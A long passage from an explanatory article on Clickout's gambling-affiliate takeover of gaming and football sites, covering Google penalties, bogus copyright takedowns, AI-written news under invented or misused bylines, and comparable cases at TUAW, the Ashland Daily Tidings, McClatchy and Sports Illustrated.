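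In March 2026, Time Extension's *Long-Running Website Has Apparently Been Nuked From Google* (2026) reported that Videogamer had disappeared from Google. It cited Lewis White, a former Videogamer staff member, who said that traffic was "near zero" and that GamesHub and The Escapist had also received site reputation penalties.

The same thing had happened earlier to Techopedia, whose content moved rapidly towards casino reviews and cryptocurrency investments after the apparent purchase. Waugh wrote in July 2026 that Google penalised the site in late 2024 and, after it recovered, penalised it again "in December", when Clickout abandoned it and made many staff redundant. He did not say which December, but in an article from July 2026 it would normally mean December 2025, which would leave a full year for the recovery and the second penalty. If he meant December 2024, both penalties and the recovery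 happened within a few weeks, which is possible if Google handled the appeal quickly.

Some evidence supports the earlier date. The redundancies would fit Finixio's reported parting with its staff at the end of 2024, and Touati had left Techopedia by the summer of 2025. But the staff may have gone to another company in the group, and the first penalty is enough to explain his departure. December 2025 is therefore somewhat more likely, but no source confirms it. By March 2026, according to Waugh, Techopedia didn't appear on Google even in searches for its name, and it had become a technology site again, with little on it.

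A source close to Esports Insider told The Esports Radar that Google had imposed a manual penalty on the site in early March 2026, and that the owners did not plan to do anything about it. The Esports Radar thought the most likely reason was site reputation abuse. On 25 March, Waugh found that searching for the site's name no longer brought it up. Press Gazette later wrote that its reporting had led Google to remove some of Clickout's sites. That reporting cannot have caused Esports Insider's removal, which happened before the first report came out.

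Less than three months later, the site was back. On 19 June, Waugh reported that Clickout had appealed against the penalty and that Esports Insider now ranked first in Britain for "non-gamstop casino", with an estimated 418,000 visits a month. Either the owners changed their minds or The Esports Radar's source was wrong about their plans.

Waugh does not explain what Clickout told Google or what it changed on the site. The result is surprising because Google expects an owner to correct every affected page before it lifts a penalty, and a site cannot easily rank first for "non-gamstop casino" without a page about such casinos. Clickout may have persuaded Google that the casino guides were now the site's own content, or removed them for the review and put them back afterwards. The penalty might also have been for something else. Whatever the reason, the site had vanished from the results in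 March and was at the top in June for one of the phrases that casino affiliates must value most, so a penalty does not necessarily destroy what the buyer paid for.

Google also reportedly penalised Gambling Insider in September 2026, but this is unconfirmed. If the report is right, the buyer of Gambling Insider, the most expensive site linked to Clickout, had only about a year of normal search traffic to start earning back at least £12m.

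### The European Commission's inquiry

Publishers have objected that Google's policy lets a dominant search engine decide how they can pay for journalism, a complaint that has little to do with companies like Clickout. Advertising and subscription income has been under pressure for years, and product recommendations, sponsored articles and voucher pages are among the few sources of revenue still growing. Many publishers produce these with commercial partners. In November 2024, Google penalised such sections at Forbes, CNN, USA Today and The Sun, among others, days before the Black Friday sales, when they would have been especially profitable.

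The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 13 November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that limits the power of the largest technology platforms. The Commission's monitoring had found that Google was demoting news sites when they included content from commercial partners. Breaking the Act can bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Pandu Nayak, Google's chief scientist for search, called the inquiry misguided and said it could harm millions of European users, according to *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate* (Rijo, 2026). A German court had dismissed a similar challenge to Google's policy, finding it reasonable and consistently applied.

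Google partly gave way. In May 2026 it offered to adjust how it applied the policy to news sites, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported, and on 28 August it announced a broader change. Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions for site reputation abuse have not affected search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since 30 August. Google may still treat the affected section of a site separately, so that over time that section ranks without help from the rest of the site. Eligible publishers can also take a dispute to mediation after asking Google to reconsider.

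Google still imposes the penalties and has changed only who sees their effect. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy", which overstates the change. The Commission said it would monitor how Google applied the new approach. Reuters did not report a decision to close the investigation, so the threat of a fine has receded but has not formally ended.

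The effect of a penalty now depends on where the searcher is. Britain is outside the European Economic Area, so a page about non-Gamstop casinos can still disappear from British results. Germany is in the area, so if Google penalised the German casino pages under Touati's byline for site reputation abuse today, people searching there would see no direct effect. Google could still rank those pages separately from the rest of Esports Insider, which would remove most of the advantage of publishing them on that site, but this happens gradually. The August notice does not mention the policy on scaled content, so Google can presumably still enforce it in Germany as before.

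### The copyright complaints

In March and June 2026, Google also removed two of Press Gazette's reports on Clickout from its results because somebody had complained that the articles infringed copyright, not because of spam.

The complaints used the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law that protects search engines and other platforms from liability for other people's infringements if they promptly remove material after receiving a notice. Waugh (2026), in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world*, explains that Google does not have to decide whether the claim is valid, or even whether the person making it exists. If the publisher challenges the notice, the platform waits 10 to 14 business days to give the complainant time to sue in a US federal court. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) argues that such a system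 rewards speed over accuracy, because the platform takes a legal risk by leaving a page up and hardly any by taking it down.

The first complaint was against Waugh's profile of Clickout, published on 25 March. An unnamed "private" entity accused Press Gazette of copying a 2024 article in the technology magazine The Verge word for word, including all its images. Ponsford (2026), in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results*, pointed out on 30 March that The Verge had not complained and that Press Gazette's investigation was original. Google also removed a follow-up by the trade site Search Engine Land after a similar complaint. It restored both articles by 31 March, in under 48 hours according to PPC Land. That was far quicker than the formal procedure, probably because search specialists had protested publicly and Press Gazette had asked Google for an explanation.

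The second complaint was against Waugh's June article on the football sites. Ponsford (2026), in *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search*, reports that an entity called DRF Corp claimed Press Gazette had copied an unrelated Reddit post about casinos not on Gamstop. Google had restored the article by 2 July, two days after Ponsford reported its removal. Google did not notify Press Gazette of either removal, and the publication learned of them from search specialists who were following the story.

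Both complaints contain the same passage about "copying our entire content word for word, including all images". The same person may have sent them, but the passage could equally come from a template. DRF Corp has filed more than 10,000 requests, and freelancers on Fiverr offer to send such notices for as little as €20. Clickout stood to benefit if the articles became harder to find, as did anyone else who earned money from the same casino pages. The complainants remain anonymous, and none of the published evidence shows that Clickout filed either complaint or paid someone to do it.

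## How writers were replaced with AI articles and invented authors

In the first months after taking over a gaming site, Clickout generally published news by human writers alongside casino pages, many of which were credited to people who seem not to exist. Early in 2026 it began to use AI for much of the news as well. In March, Waugh concluded that Clickout had given up its strategy of keeping some human writers. A former employee told him that new "AI writers" were expected at the company's British sports sites.

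### The layoffs of early 2026

Clickout paused all freelance hiring and started laying off its existing freelancers a week before it told its staff that they were losing their jobs, Straw reported for Insider Gaming in *The Escapist and Other Gaming Sites Pivot To AI, Hold Mass Layoffs*. Kotaku's sources said that Videogamer lost its human staff the week before the site reviewed Resident Evil Requiem in late February, so the staff layoffs probably came around the middle of the month. Aftermath's findings about GamesHub are consistent with that timing. From 13 February, every new story there had the same byline, Tanaka Haruto, and the file name of Haruto's picture contained "Gemini_Generated_Image", a reference to Google's AI model Gemini. Some freelancers stayed longer, including Touati, who kept his work until March.

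Waugh estimated that Clickout had fired up to 20 staff at The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider. Straw wrote that almost all the editorial staff were going. Neither gave a count for each site, and nobody has published a figure for freelancers. Some of the staff may not yet have been fired when Waugh wrote. Lloyd Coombes of The Escapist wrote that his role was "up for redundancy", and the Esports Radar reported that Tom Daniels, who had worked at Esports Insider for more than five years, said in March that he was "at risk of redundancy". British employers use such phrases for the consultation that comes before a dismissal.

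Daniels's statement came during a second round of redundancies, which followed Google's penalty on Esports Insider. Google is harder to blame for the February layoffs, because Videogamer's disappearance from search results became public only in March. Straw attributed those layoffs to "a heavy pivot to AI content". People at Videogamer told Waugh that the new owner began loading the site with AI-written stories about casinos late in 2025. Managers then froze budgets and told staff to reapply for new roles training AI "writers".

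Training in this sense probably meant writing instructions for a chatbot, giving it examples and correcting its drafts. These seem to be the jobs that Straw called "AI Editors", of which Clickout meant to keep only a few. Cat Bussell, the features editor at Videogamer, told Aftermath that Clickout had offered her one of these jobs without explaining what it involved. She refused, as did many of her colleagues, and called the idea "unethical in the extreme" because AI was incapable of criticism or meaningful analysis. No source identifies anyone who accepted. If the journalists who knew the subject mostly refused, the company lost the people most likely to notice errors in the AI drafts.

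Straw reported a belief that departing employees had to sign a non-disclosure agreement about the layoffs to receive severance pay, but he named no source, and nobody has published the agreement. The A.V. Club repeated the claim, adding only the word "apparently". Bussell criticised the company under her own name, so she may not have signed, or the terms may have been narrower than Straw heard.

There is better evidence of an earlier attempt to link pay to silence. In July 2025 Warnock-Estrada and two other new writers at GamesHub, Max Moeller and John Hansen, began to suspect that some of their colleagues were AI accounts. On 29 July the headline of every story on the front page changed to "this site is a scam". The site was back to normal within about an hour, and Moeller later took credit for the change in a YouTube video that featured all three writers. Aftermath saw documents in which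 Lee Astley, Clickout's head of news, suggested that the company would pay the writers what it owed and asked them to take down "misleading or inaccurate" public statements about GamesHub, including the video. They did not agree, and Clickout did not pay them.

### The tools and the labels

The training video that Touati left running was about "humanising" AI text, which usually means editing it to read as though a person wrote it, for example by varying the sentences and cutting stock phrases. Some programs do this automatically, and their sellers often advertise them as a way to get past AI detectors. Waugh does not describe the video's advice, so it may have taught ordinary editing or how to hide the use of AI. Humanising improves the style of a text but does not correct factual errors, such as a wrong score in a match report.

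Multiple sources told Aftermath that Clickout's sites also had access to custom AI agents that could "emulate the style" of key staff at the gaming sites. Such an agent is typically a chatbot with standing instructions and perhaps a collection of someone's articles to imitate. Aftermath gained access to one made for a major gaming site in the group and asked it why it existed. Its answers suggested that it was instructed to produce casino news and coverage of game releases, but Aftermath could not verify who had made it.

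The answers are weak evidence, because a language model can often repeat its instructions but can also make up plausible ones. The agent's maker is also unidentified. Anyone with a subscription to a commercial chatbot can set up such an agent in a few minutes, so an employee might have done it without telling the company. Clickout mentioned "our AI agents" in its July statement, which confirms that it uses agents of some kind, but not that they imitate people.

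An agent that copies an editor's style could just be a way to keep a site's writing consistent while the editor works there, but after a layoff it would let the owner keep using the style of someone it no longer paid. None of the reports links a published article to such an agent or mentions an agent that imitated Touati.

The evidence about Clickout's labels is firmer, because Aftermath verified screenshots of them. The company used Monday, an online tool for managing work, to label articles by how much AI had gone into them. Green meant "AI Minor", yellow meant "AI Standard" and red meant "AI Significant". Articles that people had mostly written were labelled "Human Dominant". Several game guides on The Escapist were labelled "AI Significant", while news such as Sony's decision to close the game studio Bluepoint was labelled "Human Dominant".

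Most of The Escapist's content was labelled "Human Dominant" when Aftermath published its investigation, so the site was not entirely machine-written at that point. But the screenshots come from around the time of the layoffs, and some of the people who produced that content may have left soon afterwards. Aftermath doesn't explain who assigned the labels or how much AI text an article could contain before it moved to the next colour.

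The labels are also relevant to Touati's complaint. If the five May articles went through the same system, Clickout had a record of how much AI was used in them, which Touati could only infer.

### How to make an author

The invented authors on these sites typically have a portrait, a short biography and a nearly empty social media account. At GamesHub, Warnock-Estrada was uploading her own photograph when she came across a gallery of portraits that she believed were AI-generated. Several of these portraits were also on the site's "Meet the Team" page.

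One supposed member of the team, Maelis Hartley, published more than 100 articles about gambling after 22 July 2025, the day Hartley's X account first posted. The only reply to that post, "Nice one, Maelis! Really solid roundup", came from the account of Ella Wren, supposedly an editor at GamesHub, whose portrait was in the same gallery. By August, the woman in Hartley's profile picture had a different nose, different eyes and much shorter hair. Hartley did not appear in the screenshots of GamesHub's internal chat that Aftermath obtained. Aftermath found no clear sign of whether AI had written Hartley's articles, and a person could have written them under a made-up name.

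Benny Carter's profile appeared on Videogamer in late October 2025, around the time Clickout began running the site. It described Carter as "a veteran gaming journalist with 10+ years' experience" and listed an "MA in Media and Communications" from Oxford. (Hartley's biography had also claimed "10+ years".) When Aftermath asked the university, its information compliance team could find no record of Carter. The team added that Oxford teaches no MA courses and that it knew of no degree course called Media and Communications, past or present, so a pen name or change of name could not account for the claimed degree.

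Brian Merrygold, another Videogamer author, had a profile picture whose file name began "ChatGPT-Image-Oct-20-2025-11_57_34-AM". ChatGPT gives images names of this form when a user downloads them, so the name is good evidence that somebody made the picture with ChatGPT at about that time. It is weaker evidence that Merrygold was invented, because a real writer might prefer an artificial portrait for privacy. Waugh's other findings make that explanation unlikely. Pangram rated Merrygold's biography and articles as AI-generated, and Waugh concluded that everything about Merrygold was fake.

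Merrygold's biography called him "an experienced iGaming and sports betting analyst" and a "lifelong gamer at heart". It reads as if someone wrote it for a casino page and then added a few words about games. The picture dates from four months before the layoffs, when Videogamer still had human staff and the AI-written stories were about casinos. So the site already had an invented author when its journalists left, and in February it put his name on a major game review.

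A few minutes of searching will show that most of these authors are invented, because they have no past outside the site that publishes them. Touati had a career and two years of published articles, so a suspicious reader who looked him up would have found a real journalist, whether or not anyone chose his name for that reason.

### The Resident Evil Requiem review

Videogamer's review under Merrygold's name gave the horror game Resident Evil Requiem 9 out of 10. Metacritic, which averages critics' scores, listed the review with more than 100 others, according to The A.V. Club's *Metacritic drops VideoGamer’s AI slop review of Resident Evil Requiem*. Readers soon complained that the writing "reeks" of AI and that its author didn't seem to exist.

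Kotaku found the review full of clichés and generalities. Engadget's *An AI-generated Resident Evil Requiem review briefly made it on Metacritic* noted its contrived metaphors and said it contained little that someone couldn't learn from a trailer, but cautioned that it is hard to be certain whether a text is AI-generated. A review can also be vague because game publishers often restrict what early reviews may reveal, but other critics faced the same restrictions and their reviews did not attract the same suspicion.

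Every Videogamer story carried a promise at the top that the site's experts "spend hours testing and reviewing the latest games", but nothing suggests that anyone did so for this review. Its score was one of more than 100 on Metacritic and hardly changed the average, so the review probably did little to mislead buyers about the game's quality. It did more damage to Metacritic, whose averages are useful only if critics have played the games they score.

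Metacritic deleted the review. Its co-founder Marc Doyle told Waugh that problems such as plagiarism and AI-generated reviews can arise after a publication changes owners or loses its writers. Metacritic's policy is then to cut ties with the publication indefinitely, pending an investigation. Aftermath reported that Metacritic removed Videogamer from its database on 26 February. PC Gamer's *An AI-generated review of Resident Evil Requiem* noted that the site had laid off its real editorial staff weeks before.

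### The errors on the football sites

Manchester City beat Brighton 4–0 in the 2026 Women's FA Cup final, but She Kicks reported the score as 2–0. Waugh used a screenshot to show that the report also named the wrong goalscorers and described the goals incorrectly. It included several players who were not in the teams or had already left their clubs.

The report named Gareth Taylor as Manchester City's manager and quoted him, although he had left the club the year before and now managed Liverpool. Waugh could find the quotes only on She Kicks and on OneFootball, a football news service that had reprinted the report. Another She Kicks article named Matt Beard as Liverpool's manager, though he had left in 2025 and died that September.

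Both managers would have been correct at the start of 2025. A language model that relies on old training data, without looking up the news, makes this kind of mistake. A careless person working from an old article could make it too, but would be less likely to invent the goals.

Sportscasting, another site linked to Clickout, published an article about British Vogue's interview with the England footballer Declan Rice. The article quotes him as saying of the England squad, "There are no cliques, it's just one big group". Waugh found neither this remark nor the rest of the quotation in the Vogue interview or elsewhere online. Pangram rated the article as entirely AI-generated. The invented words are friendly and would hardly harm Rice, so nobody is likely to complain about them, which makes them easy to miss. On Football Blog, an article about a press conference by the Tottenham manager Roberto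 De Zerbi had an AI-generated picture that looked nothing like the real event.

### Were there human checks?

These errors were already public when Clickout told Waugh in July that it used AI "in tandem with human checks and edits". A checker could have found the right cup final score in seconds and verified Rice's remarks by opening the interview that the article was about. Either nobody compared these articles with the facts before publication, or whoever did missed mistakes that a check should catch.

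She Kicks took the cup final report down quickly, so somebody was paying attention after publication, but OneFootball had already reprinted it. Editors may also have corrected mistakes in other articles in time, leaving no trace for a reporter to find. Waugh presented the failures he had found and did not test a random sample, so his article cannot show how often the sites got things wrong. Clickout at least conceded that its agents made mistakes when it said it was still making them "more accurate".

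An honest editor can overlook an error in a draft, but somebody had put the false biographies on the sites, including Carter's degree and Merrygold's portrait. Checking the articles more carefully would not have corrected those biographies.

By October, Esports Insider was using the byline "ESI Editorial Team", which does not name an invented person. But according to Abu-Fadel, the byline's description lists verification among the uses of automated tools, so software may now do some of the checking as well as the writing. At Gambling Insider, where journalists described staff cuts after September, some casino promotions that appeared to contain AI text had introductions by human writers.

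### Pay and working conditions

Many people who worked for Clickout did not consider it a bad employer. Writers repeatedly told Aftermath that Clickout's pay and conditions were better than at gaming sites owned by competitors such as Valnet and Gamurs. Several freelancers disliked the gambling content, some on moral grounds, but praised their editors and said that the work was stable and the company always paid on time. Warnock-Estrada, who had written features for Valnet's Game Rant, earned $135 for an eight-hour shift of about six stories at GamesHub, more than her earlier games writing jobs had paid.

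Others had worse experiences. Moeller missed the style guides and helpful editors he had known elsewhere, and a former employee told Waugh that guidelines changed every other week with little explanation. Some staff said they had earned as little as $1,200 a month for eight articles a day. In February 2026, people at Videogamer said the company still owed them money. This conflicts with the praise for its punctual payments, unless the payment problems began with the layoffs.

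Conditions at the rivals have since worsened. Waugh (2026) reported in *Confusion and anger as publisher moves journalists to pay-per-click contracts* that in late May 2026 Valnet stopped paying about 30 freelancers at its site TheGamer for the amount they wrote and began paying only for clicks. A former editor there expected this to halve their income. In November, Game Rant set a standard of 90 articles a month for a base payment of $1,250, according to Ryan (2026) in *Game Rant Introduces In-House AI Tool, Cuts Writers*.

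| Site and period | Reported pay | Pay per article |
|---|---|---|
| GamesHub, July 2025 (Aftermath) | $135 for about six stories | $22.50 |
| Clickout sites, lowest rate reported in March 2026 (Waugh) | $1,200 a month for eight articles a day | About $7, in a five-day week |
| TheGamer, since late May 2026 (Waugh) | $8 per 1,000 clicks, no base payment | Depends on readers |
| Game Rant, since November 2026 (Ryan) | $1,250 a month for 90 articles, plus $3 per 1,000 visits | $13.89 before the bonus |

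A writer at TheGamer would need about 2,800 clicks on an article to earn what GamesHub paid per article. A former Game Rant contributor told Ryan that the old rate was about $50 an article for 30 or more articles a month, which came to at least $1,500. Under the new terms, that writer would have to produce three times as many articles and attract about 83,000 visits a month to earn the same. William Harris of Valnet told Ryan that the target helps the site plan its coverage and that the new payments reward the work readers value most.

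Games journalists had few better offers. Valnet laid off at least 25 people at Polygon after buying it in 2025, and Gamurs made cuts at several sites that spring. Patrick Garratt, who edits a games industry newsletter, told Waugh that jobs had been growing less secure for years and that generative AI was becoming "too tempting for some to ignore". Some of the journalists Clickout laid off might have lost their jobs under any owner. The Escapist barely made money, according to Touati's manager, and its previous owner had chosen to sell it.

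Still, human writers were cheap compared with the sites. At GamesHub's daily rate, 20 people working five days a week would cost about $700,000 a year, while Clickout reportedly paid at least £12m for Gambling Insider alone. Salaried staff in Britain probably earned more, but even at twice that rate, their annual wages would have been a small fraction of that price. Clickout could apparently have afforded to keep its writers if it had thought human-written news would protect its casino pages. It may have decided that AI articles would protect them just as well, or that Google would penalise the sites whoever wrote the news.

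Valnet has so far combined AI with human labour differently. Game Rant's new in-house system can suggest ideas, pre-fill parts of an article and edit it, but the site still expects human contributors to publish 90 articles a month themselves.

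## Other ways in which names and articles have been separated

Two years before Touati found his name on articles he had not written, the same thing happened to former writers of an Apple news site. Publishers have also changed the names on old articles, put reporters' names on AI versions of their work, and made up authors.

### Real names on revived websites

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a well-known site about Apple products until its owner, AOL, closed it in 2015. In July 2024 it began publishing again, under the names of people who had last worked there more than ten years earlier. According to Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024), Yahoo had sold the web address that year to a company called Web Orange Limited, without the archive. (Yahoo also owned Engadget, which was therefore reporting on a sale by its own parent company.)

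TUAW's new owner made its own archive of the site's old articles. According to the website, its team rewrote them from copies on archive.org, a public library of saved web pages. The website did not specify whether AI had done the rewriting, but 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* describes the results as real articles that somebody had run through a summarisation tool. TUAW also showed AI-generated portraits in place of the writers' own photographs.

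Christina Warren, who left TUAW in 2009 and later worked for Microsoft and GitHub, used social media to draw attention to the articles. The site credited her with work going back to 2004, three years before she started there. Whoever rebuilt the archive evidently had not tried to match the rewritten articles to their original writers. Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* reports that Mike Schramm, another former writer, learned that the site was using his name only when 404 Media contacted him.

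After the publicity, TUAW replaced many of the names with generic ones, changing "Christina Warren" to "Mary Brown", for example. The site did not answer Engadget's questions, and MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) notes that the AI articles stayed online. Clickout handled Touati's complaint in much the same way in June 2026. Changing the name helps the writer, but readers still don't know where the text came from.

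The Ashland Daily Tidings, a southern Oregon newspaper founded in 1876, closed in January 2023. Its website soon came back with eight listed contributors, including Joe Minihane. In his first month, articles under his byline described skiing on Mount Ashland, eating at 15 restaurants in Roseburg and hiking in the far east of the state. The real Minihane is a journalist in Britain who had been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland. He knew nothing about the articles until Oregon Public Broadcasting (OPB) contacted him, Haas (2024) reports in *AI slop is already invading Oregon's local journalism*.

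OPB tried to trace all eight contributors by searching social media and contacting former employers. Two were correspondents for the Daily Mail in London, two had worked as journalists in southern Oregon, two seemed to live in South Africa, and one had no history as a journalist elsewhere. Three people who replied said they did not know the site was using their names or pictures. After OPB started asking, more than half the contributors disappeared from the staff page, and other names replaced theirs on existing articles. Nobody from the site answered OPB, but these changes mean that someone was reading its messages or at least watching for trouble.

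Haas states as fact that the operators used AI, but his evidence is mainly of copying, and that evidence is strong. Bert Etling, a former Daily Tidings editor who now runs the local site Ashland.news, saw his own reporters' findings and quotations republished under new headlines with slightly different wording. OPB's journalists had the same experience. Software is the obvious way to rewrite so many articles cheaply, but Haas does not describe testing the articles for AI use.

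The operators earned money from ordinary display advertising, which pays a few dollars for every 1,000 times an advertisement is shown. Google removed its advertisements from the pages that broke its rules, though the site's front page still carried them on 2 December 2024. Steve Saslow, who owned the newspaper when it closed, had asked lawyers to pursue the operators for copyright infringement. The lawyers told him that the operators were outside the United States, probably in China, and that finding them would be like "pursuing a phantom". He decided not to spend the money. The website listed a Texas company, Difference Media, as its owner since 2021, but an official there had never heard of the Daily Tidings.

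### Old articles changed at GamesHub

At Clickout's site GamesHub, journalists had the opposite problem. They had written the articles, but the new management changed the text or the name.

Chris Button's name stayed on his old articles after somebody added the casino links. He emailed the new management asking it to remove his author profile and received no reply. His picture later disappeared from the "Meet the Team" page, but Aftermath does not report that anyone restored his articles. Another former freelancer, Alessandro Fillari, complained that the new owners had defaced his work with "gateways to exploitative and toxic content". Readers cannot tell that the casino links were added later, so it looks to them as if Button and Fillari recommended the casinos.

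Meghann O'Neill lost her byline on an article about the game Planet of Lana. On 18 March 2024, archive.org saved a copy with her name on it, but by December 2025 the article was credited to Peter Morgan, whose profile indicated that he had started writing for GamesHub in August 2025. His name was also on other articles from before he started, and a former editor told Aftermath that they had never commissioned anything from Morgan in 2023 or 2024. Morgan did not respond to Aftermath, which did not establish whether he exists.

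An attempt to remove former writers may have caused the change. In August 2025, Mimi Curran of Creative Hubs Group, which had sold GamesHub, told Aftermath that the site had removed all current and former employees "at our insistence". If an administrator deleted the writers' WordPress accounts and moved their articles to a new account called Peter Morgan, that would have produced what Aftermath found. Morgan's profile also dates from August 2025. There is no direct evidence that this happened, and O'Neill may not have been among the people Curran meant.

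After Curran's assurance, Clickout added more people to the "Meet the Team" page, including Fillari and three other freelancers who had not written for GamesHub since the sale. Their names made the new site look like a continuation of the old one. Clickout did not answer Aftermath's questions.

O'Neill's article shows that a byline on a Clickout site could be newer than the text beneath it. If the same is true of the 28 casino articles, that would support Touati's statement that he did not write them, but it would also make it less certain that AI did, depending on how old the articles were.

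### McClatchy's content scaling agent

The American newspaper chain McClatchy, which publishes 29 daily papers, has used its reporters' names more openly. Early in 2026 it introduced a "content scaling agent", a tool that runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude and makes new versions of articles the papers have already published. TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'* explains how it works. A journalist enters the web addresses of one or more articles and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool then writes a version of 200 to 1,500 words, a list of highlights, a video script or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google. In April, for example, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain that might remove the scales customers weigh themselves on. Eight days later it published a 212-word bulleted version that linked to the original.

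The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, an early test site, first ran these versions under a generic AI byline. In February McClatchy began to put reporters' names on them, according to *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*, published by The NewsGuild, the union that the paper's journalists later joined. At the Sacramento Bee, a contract already let reporters withhold their bylines in protest, and 31 of the 35 union members told management on 27 March that they would do so. The editor agreed five days later to leave their names off, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*.

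The credit on an AI version thus came to depend on which paper published it and what its union had negotiated:

| Newspaper | Union in April 2026 | Credit on AI versions |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | No | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| Miami Herald | Yes | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
| Sacramento Bee | Yes | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

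The Miami wording is the most accurate, since readers learn from it both that AI produced the text and whose reporting it used. The Pennsylvania wording could mean that the reporter had asked AI for help. Pearl also noticed this difference in *A Newspaper Is Allegedly Slapping Humans' Names on AI Stories*. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, said that some reporters in Wichita and Raleigh chose to use their ordinary bylines because they had substantially reworked the AI drafts. She thought such articles might not need an AI label.

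Vetter defended the use of reporters' names at a staff meeting on 17 March. She said that McClatchy owned the articles and so had "every right to use their work", and that she did not want to give AI the credit for reporting that people had done. She said "we're going to use their name" unless a contract let reporters remove their bylines, in which case the company would still use their work but without crediting them.

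Her colleague Eric Nelson gave a commercial reason, saying that the company needed "more stories" and "more inventory", meaning more pages, and that reporters' names would show Google that the articles had "authority". It is uncertain how much a byline helps a page's ranking, but a publisher only has to believe that it helps to have a reason to use one. Nobody at Clickout has explained why a site would want a real writer's name on an article the writer did not produce, but Nelson's remark suggests a plausible motive.

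A publisher's ownership of an article does not make its original author responsible for every later version, and the reporters were mainly concerned about responsibility. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter and vice-chair of the Bee's union, had interviewed the families of people killed in traffic accidents. She told Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) that she now had to warn people like them that her employer might feed their stories to a chatbot. "We don't want it to be done in our name, literally," she said. The union did not oppose every use of AI. Reporters at the Idaho Statesman also worried that refusing would reduce their page views, which managers tracked, so even a reporter with the right to refuse might hesitate to do so.

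In April, the Bee published an AI version of an article about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, which confused the experiences of different women. *Erroneous AI* (Setty, 2026) reports that the original article's reporters had checked the new version and missed the mistake. An editor removed the sentence, but the paper published no correction. Greg Farmer, McClatchy's head of local news, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that the editor had only found it unclear which witness had made a statement. If he is right, the fault was small, but in such an article it matters a great deal who said what. The case also suggests that a reporter's check is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because someone who knows the story well may read the correct version into an ambiguous sentence.

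Unions at several papers filed grievances, arguing that McClatchy had introduced the tool without the advance notice their contracts required. At the end of June, journalists at five papers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that prohibits the company from replacing them with AI. It also requires union journalists to oversee any AI that does their work, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* adds that the contract bars the company from using AI to impersonate them and from disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes. All seven journalists at the Centre Daily Times had also joined a union, and in August they won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty.

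On 10 September McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, about 40 per cent of its NewsGuild members, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that AI was not the reason. Lange said her paper's contract prevents AI from leading "directly" to layoffs, wording that still allows layoffs AI causes indirectly. Bryan Clark, who lost his job at the Idaho Statesman, said the union would go to arbitration if McClatchy used AI to do the work of those who had left.

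*Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that many newsrooms did respect reporters' refusal to lend their names, and put editors' names and an AI disclosure on the articles instead. The reporters have therefore largely won the argument about their names, though many have lost their jobs. No ruling on the grievances appears to have been published. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) cites a recording of a staff meeting on 6 November, where executives presented a plan to build AI agents into the whole company's daily work and start four lifestyle websites. They said paid digital subscriptions had fallen by 17 per cent in a year and the number of visitors by 39 per cent.

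### Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers

In November 2023 Futurism reported that the American magazine Sports Illustrated had published product reviews by people who did not seem to exist. One of them, Drew Ortiz, had a biography about his love of the outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said the reviews came from an outside company, AdVon Commerce, which had assured it that people had written and edited them under pen names. Futurism's sources said AI had produced some of the content. The Arena Group removed the reviews and ended its partnership with AdVon.

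Clickout's invented authors closely resemble Ortiz, and they too appeared on pages that earn money when a reader buys something. But a magazine that used an outside supplier could blame the supplier, while Clickout itself ran GamesHub and Videogamer, where its invented authors appeared.

### How Touati's case compares

The writers at TUAW and the Daily Tidings did not consent to what happened, and most learned of it from somebody else. Button and O'Neill had agreed to publish their articles on GamesHub, but presumably not with a gambling advertisement at the end or a stranger's name at the top. At McClatchy, consent depended on the contract, so two reporters doing the same job in different cities could have different rights over their names. An invented author has no rights to violate, but if a person wrote the text, that person might still deserve the credit.

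The harm also varies. Warren, Minihane and Button risked blame for things they had not written, and O'Neill lost credit for her own work. At Sports Illustrated, the harm fell on readers, who could not judge a reviewer's experience because the reviewer did not exist. Readers of McClatchy's AI versions were in a much better position if the label was clear and the facts were right. The false Daily Tidings also harmed Ashland.news by copying reporting that Ashland.news had paid for.

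A careful reader might have caught most of these deceptions. Minihane would have had to travel more than 1,200 miles for ten stories in a month. TUAW's writers had artificial faces and seemed to have returned after a decade, and a search for Ortiz's portrait led to the shop that sold it. O'Neill's missing byline was much harder to notice, because Morgan's name on a games article looks normal unless someone compares the article with an archived copy.

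Touati's name was at least as hard to question. He had worked for Clickout's sites until March 2026, so an article under his name in May would not have surprised anyone who had read him before. Even the casino pages fit his public record, since he had once written marketing copy for online gambling. Warren could point out that she had left her job 15 years earlier, and Minihane that he was across an ocean from his supposed office, but Touati had to explain that he had left eleven weeks before.

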